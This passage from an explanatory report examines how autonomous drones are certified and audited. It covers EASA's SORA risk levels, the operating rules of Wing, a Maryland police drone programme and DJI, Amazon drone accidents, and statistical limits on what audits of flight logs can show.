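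EASA also has a sensible test for AI tools used during development. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently verifies all its output, but it needs approval if people rely on the output unchecked. By that standard, a language model that drafts rules from a regulation is acceptable as long as experts check every rule.

### What aviation authorities accept as evidence

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that certification is a legal judgement more than a scientific one. An independent body decides whether a system complies with the regulations, usually using technical standards. Fisher and colleagues found that most standards contained little about autonomy.

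For drones in the EU's specific category, the main evidence is the operator's risk assessment, usually done with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) method. When EASA (2025) adopted SORA 2.5, it left version 2.0 in force, but national authorities can switch to the new version sooner. According to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025), Norway accepted new applications under the old version only until 31 March 2026.

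EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Its target for mid-air collisions is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

The operator first rates the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below, then rates the risk to other aircraft from the type of airspace. Precautions can lower both ratings. Together they give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level), which determines how much evidence the authority needs:

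| SAIL | Evidence about the drone's design | Failure-free test hours that can support it | Failure rate this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Designer's declaration | 30 | 1 in 10 hours |
| II | Designer's declaration | 300 | 1 in 100 hours |
| III | Designer's declaration | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| IV | EASA design verification report | Not feasible | – |
| V and VI | EASA type certificate | Not feasible | – |

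The last column follows from EASA's 95% confidence level, at which T hours without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/T. Showing with flight tests alone that a drone meets the target of one death per million hours would take about 3 million hours without a death, or 342 years for one drone flying continuously. The method instead combines a modest failure rate with limits on where the drone flies and what happens when it fails.

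EASA rates each precaution on how much it reduces risk and how well the operator can prove that it does, and the lower of the two ratings counts. At the lowest level of proof, a declaration is enough, although the authority may ask to see the evidence. At the highest, the authority or a body it designates verifies the claim. If the operator relies on a highly reliable system to keep the drone inside its permitted area, the authority should require an EASA report on that system even at SAIL I.

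Test hours count only if they cover the full range of intended conditions and follow the procedures the operator will use. Even then, testing is a poor way to find rare combinations of events. If an alarm followed by a critical battery occurs once in 2,000 hours on average, a 3,000-hour test has a 22% chance of missing it. Model checking finds such a case however rarely it occurs, provided the search reaches it. EASA also accepts simulation as evidence for emergency procedures at the middle level of proof, if the operator shows that the simulation represents reality well enough. The 309-foot error in Webster and colleagues' first model shows why this condition is necessary.

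This risk assessment does not cover privacy or data protection, though an authority may consider privacy separately. The proof that the drone warns people within two seconds therefore belongs in the warehouse company's data protection impact assessment, along with the detector's measured miss rate and the stakeholders' verdicts on specific cases.

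## Judging drones already in service

The firefighting drone's rules are public, so anyone can check them. Companies and police forces that fly drones every day mostly publish privacy statements, staff policies and documents written for regulators. These contain the operator's promises and sometimes show which aim has lower priority when two conflict. An auditor needs the drones' logs to check whether the drones behave as promised.

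### A delivery service

Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, plans up to 75 launch sites in Houston, each handling up to 400 deliveries a day. The FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026) describes the operation in detail. Wing prepared the document under the FAA's supervision, so it is better evidence of the company's plans than of how its drones behave.

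Software plans each route before take-off, and the drone cruises at 150 to 300 feet. At the customer's address it hovers at 23 feet for about 30 seconds and lowers the package on a line. Pilots supervise many aircraft at once, and Wing says that individual flights need no human interaction.

Wing protects privacy mainly through its choice of camera. In an older statement, it described the cameras as low-resolution and black-and-white, with no live feed and no way to point or zoom them, and said people are not recognisable while the drone is flying to a delivery. But a person appears 6.5 to 13 times as many pixels across when the drone is at 23 feet as when it is at cruising height. The privacy policy in Wing's *Service Terms & Conditions* also lets the company identify people in the pictures "in rare cases" to enforce its policies, at least for orders placed directly with Wing. The policy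 sets no fixed retention period for the pictures. Manna, another delivery company, says its drones take one low-resolution picture to check that the drop zone is clear and delete it after the delivery.

The choice of where to fly and land is the main protection for people below. The planning software varies the routes so that no neighbourhood gets all the flights. If a drone cannot finish its delivery, it returns or makes a slow "contingency landing". Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* says the drone aims for places less likely to contain people, such as trees or fields. At the delivery point, a learned vision model labels what is below, and the drone moves aside if a car is in the way. Wing's *Do delivery drones have cameras?* mentions roads, trees and cars in this context, but not people, so an auditor should ask how well the model detects people.

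The planner also routes flights around restricted airspace. In flight, the drone receives the positions that most crewed aircraft broadcast in busy airspace, and it can change course or land to avoid those aircraft. A pilot can also order a landing, according to Wing (2024). Wing's drones give way to police drones that the company knows about.

These practices imply a rough ranking. Avoiding people and crewed aircraft takes priority over completing the delivery and protecting the drone, so the drone may end up in a tree. Avoiding schools and daycare centres is a soft constraint, because Wing "generally" does not fly over them unless it has a specific purpose and coordinates with whoever runs the site.

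However, the ranking is only partial. If a helicopter approaches while the drone is over a crowded street, descending reduces the risk of a collision but increases the risk to people below, and none of these documents ranks one risk above the other. They also don't specify whether the drone should still avoid schools during a contingency landing, when a playing field may be the nearest open ground.

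The FAA's assessment covers twelve categories of impact, including noise, wildlife and farmland, but not privacy. Helicopter operators had a similar difficulty with a broader FAA review of drone delivery. Their trade association, VAI, reports in *FAA pre-releases FONSI for UAS drone delivery PEA* (2026) that the FAA treated VAI's recommendations on heliports and shared low-altitude airspace as outside the scope of an environmental review.

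### A police programme

Some US police departments keep drones in rooftop docks and send them to emergency calls, often ahead of the officers. In Maryland, Harford County Sheriff's Office's *Drone as First Responder* (2026) sets the rules for one such programme. Most of them depend on staff:

| Concern | Rule | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Record from launch to landing | The drone system |
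| Cameras | On the way to a call, keep the camera angled between 45 degrees and the horizon "whenever practicable" | The pilot |
| People below | Obey FAA rules, and notify the school police supervisor of flights over or near a school in session | The pilots |
| Restricted airspace | Fly only as the FAA has authorised, normally no higher than 200 feet | The pilots, with a ground-based radar and sensor system |
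| Emergencies | Plan for a lost link and a safe recovery | The second pilot |

On a Wing drone, the hardware limits what the camera can capture, and staff decide what to do with the pictures. In Harford, the system records everything, and the pilot has to protect privacy by tilting the camera. A busy pilot may forget, in which case the drone records every garden on the way.

Harford's policy attributes continuous recording to "system design", but other forces don't record continuously. The Los Angeles police start recording when the drone reaches the location or person of interest, according to the LAPD's *Drone as First Responder*. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures* says the camera should not record by default. An auditor should find out whether Harford's system cannot fly without recording or whether someone chose that setting.

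Harford also bans audio recording and forbids connecting the aircraft to facial recognition. As worded, the second ban does not clearly cover running facial recognition software on the footage later. New York's police drones, for example, do not use facial recognition, but a footnote in NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) allows staff to run a facial recognition search on a still from the video.

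The weather rules give the clearest ranking. Drones should stay on the ground in conditions such as gusts above 30 mph, unless the situation is urgent and the team leader approves. The pilot can still refuse, "regardless of call priority", so an urgent call can outweigh the weather limits only if both people agree. This override is sensible because the pilot, who is closest to the flight, can always choose the safer option.

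### DJI's change from blocking to warning

A manufacturer can shift enforcement of a rule from a drone's software to its pilot with a single update. For years the drone maker DJI blocked flights in restricted zones, such as those around airports and prisons, unless the user obtained an unlocking licence. On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing these blocks in the United States with warnings in its flight app, as it had started doing in Europe a year earlier. The pilot can bypass the warnings (The Droning Company, *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones*, 2025).

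DJI defended the change on several grounds. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and they had not made such blocks mandatory in the decade since DJI introduced them. DJI's zones did not always match the FAA's, which confused pilots. A pilot with instant FAA approval still had to wait for DJI to review a separate application, which could delay a rescue.

The argument about rescues is the strongest, but it is a better case for faster unlocking of authorised flights than for removing the block for everyone. A warning does not stop a pilot who ignores it. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted* adds that pilots can switch off Remote ID, the broadcast that identifies a drone, on models under 250 grams. Those models lost the block too, so there is no guarantee that they will be kept out of restricted areas or identified if they enter.

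Critics also pointed to a small DJI drone that damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles that month. The collision happened before the US change, so it is not evidence of the change's effects. DJI reported "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe but gave no figures with that statement. Europe would be a good place to test the claim because DJI made the change there in stages, starting with Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024, then Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. Researchers could compare illegal flights near airports, per hour flown, in countries with and without the block at the same time.

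The update also matters to any operator that relied on DJI's block to keep its drones out of closed airspace. Users had to click "Update" to install the new data, so two identical drones in one fleet could have followed different rules. An auditor should check which version of the data each drone has.

### Two accidents involving safety responses

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Nobody was hurt, but a battery caught fire. The factual report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which the independent website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, gives these times:

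| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | A ground crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | A drone on its planned route, about 200 feet up, hits the crane |
| Soon afterwards | A second drone hits the crane while its operator is assessing the first strike |

The next scan was due at about midday. With scans five hours apart, an obstacle that appears at a random moment goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. Amazon says its drones can react to uncharted obstacles by themselves, and the factual report does not explain why these two did not.

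The second collision should have been easier to prevent. When a drone stops reporting in mid-flight, the software could hold or divert every other flight on that route until someone knows why. This could have saved the second drone if it was far enough behind the first. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association saw signs of a "systemic problem" in the two crashes. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after.

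The other accident happened during a test in Oregon in February 2025. Amazon staff deliberately created a conflict by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above the Amazon one. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the Amazon drone detected the aircraft above, descended and hit the cart. The drone stopped on the ground, then unexpectedly climbed again, began to oscillate and crashed.

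The NTSB listed the probable cause as a failure to keep clear of an obstacle. Its report does not establish whether the drone missed the cart or detected it and treated the aircraft above as the greater danger. The first fault would call for better sensing, and the second for a different ranking of dangers or a sideways escape. The unplanned climb also shows that a safety response needs a clear end. Once the drone is on the ground, it should stay there until a person releases it.

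### How to audit a working drone

An auditor should start by asking for the rules in the form the software uses, with their ranking, thresholds and change history. For rules that staff apply, the auditor needs the written policy and a list of who may grant exceptions. None of the operators' documents described above contains a full ranking, an error rate for detecting people or a count of overrides.

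The next job is to replay the logs:

1. Take a flight's recorded sensor readings, commands and rule version.
2. Run them through a second implementation of the rules, written by someone who did not work on the first.
3. Compare what the rules required at each moment with what the drone did.
4. Trace each difference to a software error, an override or a gap in the log.

A second author is less likely to repeat a misreading of a word such as "unless".

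A replay can't detect a false sensor reading by itself. In December 2024, two Amazon test drones cut their motors at 217 and 183 feet. Faulty lidar readings had led the software to treat the drones as landed, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). A replay of those readings would have shown the software correctly applying its rule to stop the motors after landing. To find the fault, an auditor would have to compare the lidar with an independent measurement of height. The NTSB traced one of the crashes to a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The operator should therefore also replay old flights through each update before installing it.

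Staged conflicts can cover situations that the logs don't contain. Amazon's cart test is a good model because it set two dangers against each other. For a Wing drone, an auditor could simulate an approaching helicopter with a dummy below, or order a contingency landing when the preferred site is occupied. For Harford, an auditor could stage a lost link near a school or an urgent call in 35 mph gusts. The people responsible for the ranking should write down the right answer before each test so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

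A count of overrides should include exceptions made by people as well as software commands. In Harford, the team leader who approves flights in bad weather also reviews the programme's flights each month, so they may be reviewing their own decisions. Someone outside the team should check those approvals and the pilots' refusals. If pilots have never refused a flight in bad weather, they may not feel free to do so.

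The auditor should also compare flights with the emergency call records, because the drone unit's log may not include a reason for every launch. DroneXL (2024) reports that *WIRED* found that about one in ten police drone flights in Chula Vista, California, had no stated purpose and no link to an emergency call. Some of those flights may have been legitimate, but nobody could tell from the public record.

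Footage takes the most work to audit. Chula Vista once estimated that one employee would need 230 days to review and redact a month of video (DroneXL, 2025). The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) has now flown more than 25,000 missions, so an auditor can examine only a sample. For each sampled flight, the auditor should check who watched the video, who received a copy and whether every copy was deleted on time. New York's police, for example, keep drone video in the cloud for 39 months, but staff can also download it to other systems, where it would remain after the cloud copy was deleted.

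Deleting pictures promptly makes an audit harder. If Manna deletes each picture after the delivery, nobody can later check whether the drone missed a person standing in the drop zone. The company shouldn't keep bystanders' pictures just for the auditor. It can instead stage deliveries with volunteers who agree to be recorded, and let the auditor search its storage to check that no pictures from ordinary flights remain.

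### What 3,000 flights without a violation can show

The Los Angeles police drones flew about 3,000 times in a six-month pilot, according to *LAPD on Track to Launch Drone as First Responder Program* (2026). Suppose an auditor checks that many comparable flights by some operator and finds no violation. The formula used earlier for person detectors gives:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

At 95% confidence, the drone therefore breaks its rules on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 flights. The limit is less reassuring if the auditor finds a violation or uses a check that misses some:

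| Result of checking 3,000 flights | Highest violation rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| No violations, and the check would catch every one | 1 in 1,000 |
| One violation, and the check would catch every one | 1 in 630 |
| No violations, but the check catches only half | 1 in 500 |

Whether a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the rule and the number of flights. At Wing's planned maximum in Houston, 75 sites with 400 deliveries each would make 30,000 deliveries a day. That rate would then mean 30 violations a day, which might be tolerable if the drones slightly exceeded a noise limit, but not if they landed on people.

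The flights also have to be comparable. Wing updates its planning software every month, so six months of flights may cover six versions, and most of the sample could predate an error in the latest one. Wing's total of more than a million deliveries has the same limitation, and it counts deliveries "safely completed", which could include flights that broke a rule. Flights can also share a cause of failure, so the two drones that hit the crane were closer to one test of the obstacle procedure than to two.

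An auditor can learn very little about rare conflicts from an overall rate. If a conflict arises once in 500 flights, the auditor can expect about six examples in 3,000 flights. Six correct responses are compatible with a failure rate of 39% in that conflict. If it arises once in 10,000 flights, there is a 74% chance that it never occurs in the sample, so the audit would probably miss a drone that always makes the wrong choice in that conflict.

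Staging conflicts is much quicker than waiting for them to occur. As with the person detector, 59 independent tests without a failure are enough to rule out a 5% failure rate, provided the tests resemble real conditions. At one conflict per 10,000 flights, collecting 59 natural examples would take about 590,000 flights.
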